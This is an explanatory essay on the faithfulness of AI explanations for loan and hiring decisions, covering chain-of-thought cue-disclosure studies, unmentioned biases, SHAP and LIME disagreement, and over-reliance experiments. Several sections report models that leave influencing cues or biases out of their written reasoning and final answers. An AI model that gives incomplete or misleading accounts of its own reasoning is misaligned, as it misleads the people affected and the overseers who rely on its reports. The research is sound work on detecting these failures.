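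Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's summary, they found that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion systematically changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tried the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The Anthropic team also found that when training led models to exploit a cue more often, the models disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

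Young repeated the test in 2026 on twelve reasoning models whose weights are public. Six kinds of cue, planted in 498 exam-style questions, led the models to switch their answers 10,276 times. The models disclosed the cue in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size had little to do with its disclosure rate, but the type of cue mattered a great deal. When the prompt claimed that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, models disclosed this in 35.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% when the prompt claimed the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

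These rates are much higher than the ones from 2025, partly because of how they were measured. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the earlier figure, and attributes the increase to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure. Even for the same answers, the rate depends on the counting method. For the professor cue, a procedure that began with a keyword search gave 97.3%, while a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion gave 53.9%. Evidently a model can mention the professor and then present the answer as its own conclusion.

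Another of Young's results matters more to the loan applicant, because it concerns the text a bank would probably show her. A keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and never in a final answer. Young's conclusion that models "systematically suppress" the information may be too strong, since the prompt told them to select one answer and did not ask for everything that had influenced it. Still, a bank that gave the applicant only the final answer might leave out an influence recorded in its own files. It should not call that answer a summary of the model's reasoning unless it has compared the two.

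If the disclosure rate were high, a deployer could say that its model's explanations usually mention certain planted cues in an exam-style test. The explanations could still be false in other ways, or leave out influences that nobody had thought to plant.

### Unmentioned reasons in hiring and lending

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such influences in decisions about people. They had seven language models from 2025 decide on job interviews, loans and student admissions, and write out their reasoning for each decision. Another language model, rather than the researchers, read sample applications and suggested characteristics that might affect the outcome. Software then wrote two versions of each application, one that brought out the characteristic and one that removed or reversed it. The researchers counted a characteristic as having an effect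 if decisions changed more often in one direction than in the other, by more than chance would explain. They classed it as unmentioned if the models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning did not cite religion in either case. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, but in the approval it treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. A single pair proves little, because a model's answers can vary between runs. But across 2,500 applications, the model approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

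Other unmentioned effects in the loan task were of similar size. Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by up to 4.8 points, and two favoured applications in a formal style. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic shift a bias and leave open whether it is unfair. A bank might defend some of these preferences, but to do so in a letter it would have to mention them.

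With effects this small, religion probably did not change the decision for most applicants, and reasoning that left it out was accurate in their cases. The few whose decisions it did change would get the same kind of letter about debt. Peter Norvig's example of the applicant with too little collateral raises the same difficulty. A bank could truthfully report that the model's reasoning mentioned the applicant's debts, but it could not conclude that her religion or sex had played no part just because the reasoning left them out.

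The study has weaknesses. The loan applications were synthetic, and the two versions of each may have differed in more than the intended characteristic, although a quality check removed 42% of the proposed characteristics. For a third of the reported effects, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. But the method worked fairly well on preferences that were known in advance. When the researchers instructed a model to favour certain characteristics and to keep this out of its reasoning, the method detected 85% of these preferences.

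Writing the reasoning first may have made the decisions less biased. The effects in the hiring task were 3 to 5 points, compared with 6 to 12 in an earlier study that used the same CVs. That study also found evidence that written reasoning reduces bias. However, extra training in reasoning did not seem to make the models more open about their biases. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many unmentioned biases in the loan task as a related model without that training.

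Mentioning a characteristic also doesn't show that a model's explanation is accurate. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast brought up applicants' likely ethnicity far more often than the other models. In loan cases it described such facts as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Under the researchers' rules, dismissing a characteristic counts as mentioning it. A model could therefore change its decision because of ethnicity, deny that ethnicity mattered, and still avoid a finding of unmentioned bias.

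### Do the explanations help predict what a model will do?

Tests that look for omissions cannot show how much useful information an explanation contains. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if the bank's model gives high repayments as the reason for a refusal, a reader should expect it to be more likely to approve a similar applicant with lower repayments.

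They used seven datasets, on matters such as heart disease, staff turnover and income, and had 18 models answer a yes-or-no question about each case and explain the answer. Five predictor models then tried to guess how the first model would answer a similar case. They guessed once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation had delivered:

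gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation would have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The explanations helped for every model tested, with measured gains of 11% to 37% and increases in raw accuracy of 3.8 to 10.8 points. The conclusion held when the researchers replaced the explanations written for users with the models' reasoning traces.

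Self-explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have privileged self-knowledge, information about themselves that an outsider lacks. The result is evidence against Sarkar's claim that a self-explanation can be based only on the output it explains. It does not prove that a model observes its own computation. The same training shaped both the model's answers and its explanations, so an explanation could reflect the model's tendencies without such observation.

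Other evidence supports a limited form of introspection. Young cites a finding by Kadavath and colleagues that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Anthropic found a possible mechanism for a related ability in Claude. By default the model declines to answer factual questions, and a pattern that responds to familiar names switches this default off. So when Claude replies that it doesn't know which sport Michael Batkin plays, its reply depends on an internal state that tracks whether it recognises the name. That state can be wrong. When the researchers artificially activated the pattern for a known answer, Claude said that Batkin played chess. Detecting that a name is unfamiliar is also much easier than identifying which of the many facts in a loan application tipped a decision.

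Despite the average gains, Mayne and colleagues found that 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive straight on, killing four men, and making it swerve, killing four women. It let the car drive on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

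Despite that example, Mayne and colleagues do not think most unfaithful explanations conceal social bias. They suggest that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the facts that matter most to the task. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. This finding and the hiring and lending results could both be right, though they seem to conflict. If an applicant's sex changes the outcome in two or three cases out of a hundred, leaving it out of the explanation barely affects how accurately anyone can predict the model's decisions on average. But the bank may have broken the law in those cases.

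A bank that ran the prediction test on its own model with realistic applications could claim that the explanations help people predict how the model treats similar applicants. That would be useful to know, and the fluency of the letters alone could not establish it. But the test result is an average, so the bank would have no grounds for telling a particular applicant that her explanation was accurate.

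### Explanations as arguments to check

Herrewijnen and colleagues call self-explanations "questionably faithful" but want to judge them also by whether they help people make informed decisions and act effectively. They still require an explanation to be faithful, yet they argue that the existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models. If a single comma can change a model's answer, a changed answer does not prove that the content of an edit mattered. Cue tests partly avoid this problem by counting only the answers that move to the option the cue suggests. But if the tests are as unreliable as Herrewijnen and colleagues think, a bank has no good way to tell which explanations are safe to act on.

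Their more convincing proposals use the language model differently. It could put another method's explanation into plain language, with checks on what it adds or leaves out. Or it could set out arguments for and against a loan and leave the decision to a loan officer, who can judge an argument without knowing where it came from. If one argument is that the applicant's repayments are too high, the officer can confirm from the file that they come to $600 a month and decide whether that is too much for someone who earns $2,800. Sarkar similarly recommends that when a user asks for an explanation, the system should state that it cannot explain its own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

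In that arrangement the officer makes the decision, so the bank owes the applicant the officer's reasons. It can include the model's arguments in its letter to her only if the officer relied on them.

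## Do explanations calculated from the model do better?

A language model's account of its decision may have no connection with what produced the decision. A bank can get a closer connection by using separate software that tests the model on altered applications and calculates how much each feature of the application contributed to the decision. Anyone with access to the model can recalculate these feature attributions. But there are several sensible ways to do the calculation, and they can produce very different reasons for refusing the same applicant.

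### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, a method from 2016, makes many altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula, much like a scorecard, to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in this formula are the attribution. Even a complicated model may behave roughly like a scorecard for people who closely resemble the applicant, so the formula can be fairly accurate for her even if it is useless for everyone else. Someone has to decide which copies count as close. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list this decision among five kinds of choice that define attribution methods, and argue that every such method depends on at least one of them.

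Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. A popular method called SHAP applies the idea to models, with the features as the members and the output as the winnings. In its simplest form it starts from a baseline, an applicant chosen for comparison, and replaces the baseline's details with the real applicant's, one at a time. Whenever the output moves, the feature just replaced gets the credit. The credit can depend on the order of the replacements, so the method averages over every possible order:

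φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the share of the output that feature i receives.
- n is the number of features.
- S is a set of features, not including i, that already have the applicant's values, and |S| is the number of features in it.
- Σ means adding up the results for every possible S, including the empty set.
- v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the baseline's.
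- S ∪ {i} is the set S with feature i added.
- The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it down to 1, so 3! is 6. By convention 0! is 1.

The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the output from adding i to S. The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's.

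The order makes no difference for the first bank's scorecard, because each feature adds or removes its points regardless of the others. The formula therefore gives the same shares as simple subtraction.

The software needs an output for each combination of features, so the work grows quickly as features are added. Three features can be combined in 8 ways, and twenty in more than a million. A shortcut gives exact values for models built from decision trees. For other models, the software usually tries only a sample of the combinations, and Martens and colleagues warn that two runs on the same application can then produce different lists of important features.

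### Two sufficient reasons for one refusal

Suppose another lender refuses anyone whose income is low or whose debt is high, and an applicant has both problems. The table shows the rule's output for each combination of details, using two baselines, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

| Details taken from the applicant | Baseline with good income and low debt | Baseline with good income and high debt |
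|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Debt only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features, both orders count equally, so each weight in the formula is ½. Against the baseline who has neither problem, the shares are:

income = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

debt = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

Replacing either detail first turns the approval into a refusal, so the software gives that detail all the credit. Replacing the other detail then changes nothing. Averaging the results from the two orders gives each detail half the credit.

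An applicant who learns that her income was half the reason for her refusal might look for a better-paid job. The lender would still refuse her, because low income and debt are each enough for a refusal, so she would have to fix both.

A more lenient lender might refuse only people who have both problems. The output is 0 until both details come from the applicant, so her income receives ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5, and so does her debt. These are the same attributions as before, so she cannot tell from them which lender she is dealing with, even though correcting either problem would now get her the loan.

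If the stricter lender uses the other baseline, someone with a good income and high debt, the result changes completely:

income = ½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

debt = ½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

The lender would have refused this baseline applicant too, so there is no difference in outcome to divide between income and debt. A letter based on these numbers would tell the applicant that neither contributed to her refusal, although the lender considers nothing else.

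These calculations are all correct. Shapley values exactly divide the difference between one applicant's result and the baseline's among the inputs. But the applicant probably wanted to know what she would have to change, which is both her income and her debt. A counterfactual explanation could state that.

An explanation depends on which output the software explains as well as on the baseline. On the first bank's scorecard, income accounts for 14 of the 27 points that separate the woman from the typical applicant, or about half. If the software explains the bank's decision instead of her score, it attributes exactly one third each to income, repayments and the missed payment, because the typical applicant's 61 points fall below the pass mark of 38 only when all three of the woman's details replace the typical ones. The bank could truthfully report either that income was the main factor or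 that all three mattered equally.

### Methods that disagree

Data scientists who apply several explanation methods to the same decision often get different explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against refusal.

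Krishna and colleagues then tested six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One came from COMPAS, software that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes gave negatively correlated rankings, so that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more about loan applicants in a German credit dataset, perhaps because it has twenty features and the COMPAS data only seven. They also disagreed severely about news articles, where every word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, less than a tenth of the eleven top-ranked words held the same position in both lists. LIME and SHAP did agree closely on photographs, as long as the features were whole regions of the picture.

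In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Some chose a method for its theory or its publication date. Others chose the explanation that matched their intuition. That approach favours plausible explanations and may discard an accurate one when the model is doing something strange. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, only two suggested measuring which explanation was closer to the model. The other 12 are the 86% often reported as lacking a principled way to decide.

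Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey give an example that is easy to adapt to lending. Suppose a model's estimate of risk rises steeply with an applicant's debt and then levels off, following the curve 1 − e^(−5x), where debt x runs from 0 to 1. For an applicant with the maximum debt, the slope of the curve is about 0.03, so a method that measures the effect of a tiny change gives her debt little importance. A method that compares her with someone who has no debt attributes 0.99 to it. Both results describe the curve correctly, so Sarpong and Commey want people to check that two methods use the same output, features and baseline before concluding that they really disagree.

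The problem remained in 2026, when Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues traced it, in *GRANITE*, to two properties of models and data. One is interaction, where one feature's effect depends on another feature, as the effect of low income depends on debt in the two-factor example. The other is dependence between features, such as age, account balance and years as a customer, which often rise together in credit data. To see what happens if income is "absent", the software has to replace it with another income. It can draw one at random from all customers, which may create very unlikely people, or from customers who resemble the applicant in other ways, which can attribute one feature's influence to another. The methods agree when there is no interaction or dependence.

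GRANITE reduces the disagreement by dividing people into groups within which these complications are small. In the two-factor example, it could separate applicants with high debt from those with low debt. Every method would then show that income makes no difference in the high-debt group and fully determines the outcome in the low-debt group. This is an improvement, but the bank has to tell the applicant which group she is in and how the groups differ, which already reveals most of the rule.

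Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more often, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. But two methods can agree and both be wrong about which features the model relies on. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that tests a method's accuracy. It deletes the features the method ranks highest, retrains the model, and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

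Even with a single method, the attribution can change when the bank changes its model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five models on each of 24 datasets and compared their SHAP values only for cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' attributions was below 0.5 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). In one dataset, the models predicted people's incomes from census records. Logistic regression, a linear model, consistently ranked education, sex and age highest, while XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, ranked marital status, family relationship and occupation highest. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would therefore have found cause for concern in the logistic regression's explanations but not in XGBoost's.

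The two attributions can both still be faithful, since two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. But an attribution describes the model and may reveal little about the person. Martens and colleagues similarly distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A bank that answers the first question can easily leave an applicant believing it has answered the second.

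### When the bank chooses the explanation

Engineers looking for a fault may benefit from several attributions, because each can suggest something to investigate. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this a cooperative context, in which those giving and receiving the explanation want the same thing. A refused applicant and her bank are in an adversarial context. She may use the explanation to show that the bank discriminated, so the bank has an incentive to give her one she cannot use.

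The bank also has plenty of freedom to do so, because it picks the method and its settings, the people with whom the software compares the applicant, and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values clearly differed even for a patient about whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, the SHAP values of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. A deployer can produce attributions that show no sign of discrimination even when its model discriminates.

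Sarpong and Commey do not consider it a failure when two methods that calculate different quantities give different results. Bordt and colleagues agree that the quantities differ, but see this as the problem, because it lets the bank choose which quantity the applicant sees. They argue that a complicated model has no single "true reason" for a decision that a judge could check the bank's choice against. Even with the source code and training data, the judge could confirm only that the bank had run its chosen method properly, not that the method was the correct one.

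Some facts about the decision are still definite. In the two-factor example, either problem was enough for a refusal, and the applicant must correct both to be approved. Only the question of how much each problem contributed to the refusal has no single correct answer. There is also a definite answer to whether a complicated model would have approved the same application with an income of $3,000. But there may be a great many facts of this kind. Bordt and colleagues found more than a hundred different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German credit data, so a bank can tell the truth and still choose the explanation that suits it.

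A regulator could limit this freedom by fixing the method, the output and the baseline before a bank makes any decisions. It could adapt Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for researchers, which covers these choices. Banks would then have to answer the same question for every applicant. But they would still choose their own models, and Thackshanaramana's results suggest that the choice of model alone can change the reasons people receive.

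Bordt and colleagues add that an outside examiner would have to query the model to check a bank's explanations, and that an examiner who can query it can ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly for discrimination. The argument is persuasive for examiners, but applicants cannot query the model, and even an attribution with a badly chosen baseline could alert them to errors in their files.

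### From numbers to sentences

Few applicants could make sense of a list of Shapley values, so a bank might have a language model turn them into a letter. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for forecasts of household electricity use. The language model receives the forecast, the input data, the SHAP values ranked by size and some background, and writes at most six bullet points. In an earlier study, texts of this kind scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and plausibility.

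The language model mainly makes the explanation easier to read. It can replace a column name with an ordinary phrase, leave out factors that hardly mattered, and explain what a debt-to-income ratio is. But it can also add things that were never in the attribution. If it writes that a low income "would make it difficult to keep up with repayments", that is a reason lenders in general care about income, but the SHAP values don't show that the bank's model works that way. The applicant can't tell which parts of the letter come from the calculation.

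Other information tends to disappear. For the applicant with two problems, each enough for a refusal, a language model might write, "Your income and your debt contributed equally to our decision." This is a fair translation of 0.5 and 0.5, but it omits the baseline, without which the numbers have no meaning. It also suggests that improving one factor would bring her halfway to a loan. Sarpong and Commey find a similar misreading in published research, where people take a feature's share to be how much the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit. Unlike a table of unexplained decimals, the sentence looks like a full answer. In the experiments by Lukassen and colleagues, where language models stood in for readers, such texts raised confidence without improving accuracy.

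Still, a bank can check this kind of letter in a way it cannot check a self-explanation. Software can compare every factor in the letter with the attribution and reject the letter if it mentions employment stability or reverses the direction of an effect. The check ensures only that the letter matches the attribution, so the letter can be no more faithful to the model than the attribution is.

### Models simple enough to read

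In the 2019 article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed that deployers choose interpretable models, such as scorecards or short lists of rules, from the start. The lender in the two-factor example could then write, "We refuse anyone with an income below this level or debts above that level, and both apply to you." The applicant would learn that either problem was enough for a refusal and that she has to correct both. No one would have to choose a baseline or assign each factor a share of the refusal.

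The usual objection to simple models is that they make more mistakes. Thackshanaramana, and Krishna and colleagues, both report the accuracy of models they trained on tabular data, which is data in rows and columns like a bank's records. Among these models, logistic regression is the interpretable candidate because it adds up weighted features, as a scorecard does.

| Data | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network |
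|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 datasets (Thackshanaramana) | 79.2% | 82.7% (XGBoost) | 81.8% | Not reported |
| COMPAS (Krishna and colleagues) | 84% | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| German credit (Krishna and colleagues) | 74% | 69% | 75% | 70% |

Across the 24 datasets, replacing XGBoost with logistic regression would lower accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, which means 35 more errors in every thousand predictions. This matters because some of those errors would be unjustified refusals. On the COMPAS and German credit data, though, logistic regression did about as well as the best complicated model.

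These comparisons are less conclusive than they seem. The German credit test involved only 200 applicants, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance. The COMPAS models predicted the risk group that the COMPAS software had assigned, not whether people reoffended. Some of the 24 datasets come from fields far from lending, such as physics, and the models ran on default settings. Neither study tried generalized additive models, which give each feature its own curve instead of a single weight and may recover some of the lost accuracy while remaining readable. The evidence suggests that simpler models often lose only a little accuracy on tabular data, but the loss varies, so a bank should measure it on its own records before claiming that it needs a model nobody can read.

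A simple model also helps the applicant only if the bank shows her the relevant part. The scorecard is entirely readable, yet under Regulation B the bank could cite either income or debt repayments as the main reason, depending on whom it compared her with. If it sends her only a list of factors and keeps the weights secret, it retains much of the freedom that worries Bordt and colleagues. They expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing them when the deployer and the affected person have opposing interests. Even a linear model is hardly easier to read than a neural network if it has several hundred weights.

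### Decisions made from free text

Rudin's alternative works best when the data come in columns whose meaning everyone understands. But many decisions depend on text, such as a CV, a personal statement or a letter about someone's circumstances. A bank could build a readable model for these by giving every word a fixed weight, but the model would treat "missed" the same way in "I missed a payment" and "I have never missed a payment". The meaning depends on how the words combine, and a model that can capture the full variety of combinations is no longer simple.

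Attribution methods have the same problem. If a language model approves an applicant because she has "never missed" a payment, the credit belongs to the two words together, and dividing it between them gives numbers as uninformative as the 0.5 and 0.5 in the loan example. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions to single words ignore how words combine to make meaning, and they regard attribution for large language models as largely an open problem. It is also unclear whether the features should be parts of words, whole words, phrases or documents.

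A bank could have a language model read an applicant's letter and fill in a form with her income, debts and missed payments, then have a scorecard make the decision from the form. The applicant could compare the form with what she wrote and see how the scorecard reached its decision. This arrangement is sensible for facts, but much less convincing when an employer's form includes an entry such as "communication skills: 6 out of 10". The candidate would want to know why the language model gave her a 6, but the scorecard would show only how the 6 affected the result.

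## Do explanations help people judge a decision, or only reassure them?

Even an accurate explanation does little good if its reader can't tell from it whether the decision was right. A loan officer might read a system's reasons for recommending refusal before making the decision, while the applicant reads them afterwards. Nearly all the experiments put people in the officer's position and measure reliance, which is how often people follow a system's advice, and over-reliance, which is following it when it is wrong. An explanation that improves people's judgement should lead them to follow good advice more often and bad advice less often. If they follow both more often, it has mainly reassured them.

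### Reasons with nothing in them

People tend to overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who only reads an explanation doesn't have to produce one, so an applicant could read a fluent letter about a credit model and wrongly believe that she could explain the model herself.

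Designers sometimes intend an explanation to reassure people. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a test ride that the researcher Upol Ehsan took in an Uber self-driving car. Anxious passengers could watch a "pacifier" screen that showed the street from the car's point of view, with hazards in orange and red and safe areas in blue. Ehsan found the picture strange rather than calming, and it made him think about how such systems should explain themselves.

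In the best-known experiment on empty reasons, reported in 1978 by Ellen Langer and two colleagues, experimenters asked people who were about to use a photocopier to let them go first. The experimenters had either five or twenty pages to copy. They gave no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), or one that added nothing ("because I have to make copies"). The table shows how many people agreed.

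| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small request | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large request | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small request, but it made no difference for a large one. People apparently considered the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them. Each group had only 15 to 25 people, and letting someone use a photocopier is very different from judging a loan. But the pattern suggests that readers consider an explanation more carefully when they have more at stake. An applicant may read her refusal letter closely because the decision matters to her. An officer with sixty files to get through may give the reasons for each recommendation little thought, as people seemed to do when asked to let someone copy five pages.

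### Experts make up stories too

Technical training does not seem to prevent the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use charts, including charts of SHAP values, to examine a model that predicted people's incomes. The researchers had planted faults in the data, which produced odd patterns in the charts. The participants noticed some of the faults, but they also made up stories to account for the odd patterns, even though nobody had given them a misleading narrative explanation. The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and found that few could accurately describe what the charts showed, although many trusted the charts.

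Language models can now write explanations as narratives. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment from *Tell Me a Story!*, another 2025 paper led by David Martens. General users found narratives more convincing than the SHAP values behind them in 93% of cases, and more convincing than bare counterfactuals in 90%. The narratives seem to have informed people as well as convinced them. Readers who saw a narrative instead of the raw SHAP values tended to understand the model's reasoning much better when the researchers tested them, and they did not agree with the model more often.

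This is good evidence that a narrative can help people understand a feature attribution, but understanding how a model reached its output doesn't necessarily help anyone notice that the output is wrong. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens and colleagues warn of an "illusion of accountability", which could persist even if everyone understood the letter perfectly. To find out whether narratives improve decisions, researchers have to give people some bad advice and see who follows it.

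### Screening 48 health projects

One field experiment did this with people making a real selection. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social-purpose projects, had to decide which entries to its 2024 health equity challenge would advance to the next round. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes how 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 of the entries. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each one. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a rationale written by GPT-4. These rationales were self-explanations, and Lane and colleagues did not assume that they described how the model had reached its recommendation.

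Screeners who saw AI advice, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, which a screener could check against the facts. On subjective criteria, which required personal judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with a rationale. The experts were no more resistant than the others. One encouraging sign in the mouse-tracking data was that people who clicked around more after a recommendation to fail an entry on objective criteria were more likely to overrule it, especially when they had a rationale to examine.

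The researchers have since described the same experiment less favourably. The conference version, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but that the rationales brought no further improvement. The latest version, as quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), says that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". Every version that assesses quality finds that the rationales added nothing to the bare recommendation, but the versions differ on whether a recommendation with a rationale was better than no AI at all.

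According to Wright, the latest version also reports that screeners given rationales were particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject, and so turned down many more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. The paper attributes this to a fall in "productive overrides", where someone overrules bad advice. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the paper, adds that the screeners also advanced fewer weak entries. It puts agreement with GPT-4 at roughly 75% among people who saw its recommendations, with or without a rationale, and 54% among those who didn't. If those figures are right, the recommendation alone produced most of the agreement, and the rationale mainly changed how people responded to recommendations to reject.

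This result is worrying for the loan applicant, who believes the bank wrongly rejected her. But "quality" here means agreement with a panel of four experts, and no one yet knows which projects would have succeeded. The screeners also had less information about these early ideas than a lender has about an applicant's income and debts. The 12-point effect on subjective criteria suggests that rationales have more influence when there are few facts to check, so their influence might be smaller for loans and larger when an employer judges "communication skills".

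### More agreement, same accuracy

Marusich and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment, in which every case had a known answer. They recruited 320 people online and gave each of them 20 short profiles. Half the participants predicted whether a student would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether a person earned more than a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about two-thirds of the time for students and about three-quarters of the time for incomes. Some people saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, which discouraged people from skipping it.

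The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, and there was no sign that they helped people know when to be confident. But people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The increase for the persuasive style fell just short of significance, and the extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because readers found it overdone. A bank that wants its officers to follow its model may therefore do best with a neutrally worded letter.

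Marusich and colleagues then separated the cases GPT-4o got right from those it got wrong. People who saw only the prediction showed some ability to tell the two apart. With explanations, people followed both correct and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Equal increases would still have helped slightly, because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. If it is right in 14 cases out of 20, someone who follows it 10 percentage points more often in every case gains 1.4 correct answers on average and loses 0.6. An experiment with 40 people in each group could easily miss such a small gain, so the results don't show that explanations are useless on average. They do suggest that people became less selective. That might suit a bank that cares about its overall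 error rate, but it is bad for the people the model is wrong about.

The participants had less reason to be careful than a loan officer, since they earned $5 however well they did and their answers affected nobody. But they learned after each answer whether it was right, while a loan officer who refuses a good applicant will probably never find out. GPT-4o is also an old model now, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with texts from newer models and didn't expect the newer ones to change the results much.

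### A sensible account of corrupted data

In both experiments, the language model that made the recommendation also explained it. A bank might hope that an explanation based on a calculated attribution would work better. Lukassen and colleagues tested this with their texts about household electricity forecasts. The readers in all five of their experiments were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the language models that had also written the texts. The results justify testing the same thing on people, but they are not evidence of how people behave.

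In one experiment, the models estimated how far off each forecast was. Some received the text for the right week, some received a text written for a different week, and some received no text. The text for the wrong week served as a placebo because it was fluent and on topic but described another forecast.

| | No text | Right text | Text from another week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
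| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

The right text did not significantly improve accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding a text raised confidence regardless of its content, and compare this with Langer's photocopier experiment. The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The placebo text's effect on confidence just missed statistical significance, and in another of their experiments even the right text did not significantly raise confidence once the models had the SHAP values and accuracy figures.

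Their last experiment produced a much larger effect. They corrupted the electricity data by making recent consumption look far too low in cold seasons and far too high in warm ones, which made the forecasts unreliable. The models flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a text, but only 15% with one. The model that wrote the texts had received SHAP values calculated from the corrupted data, and it described them as though nothing were wrong.

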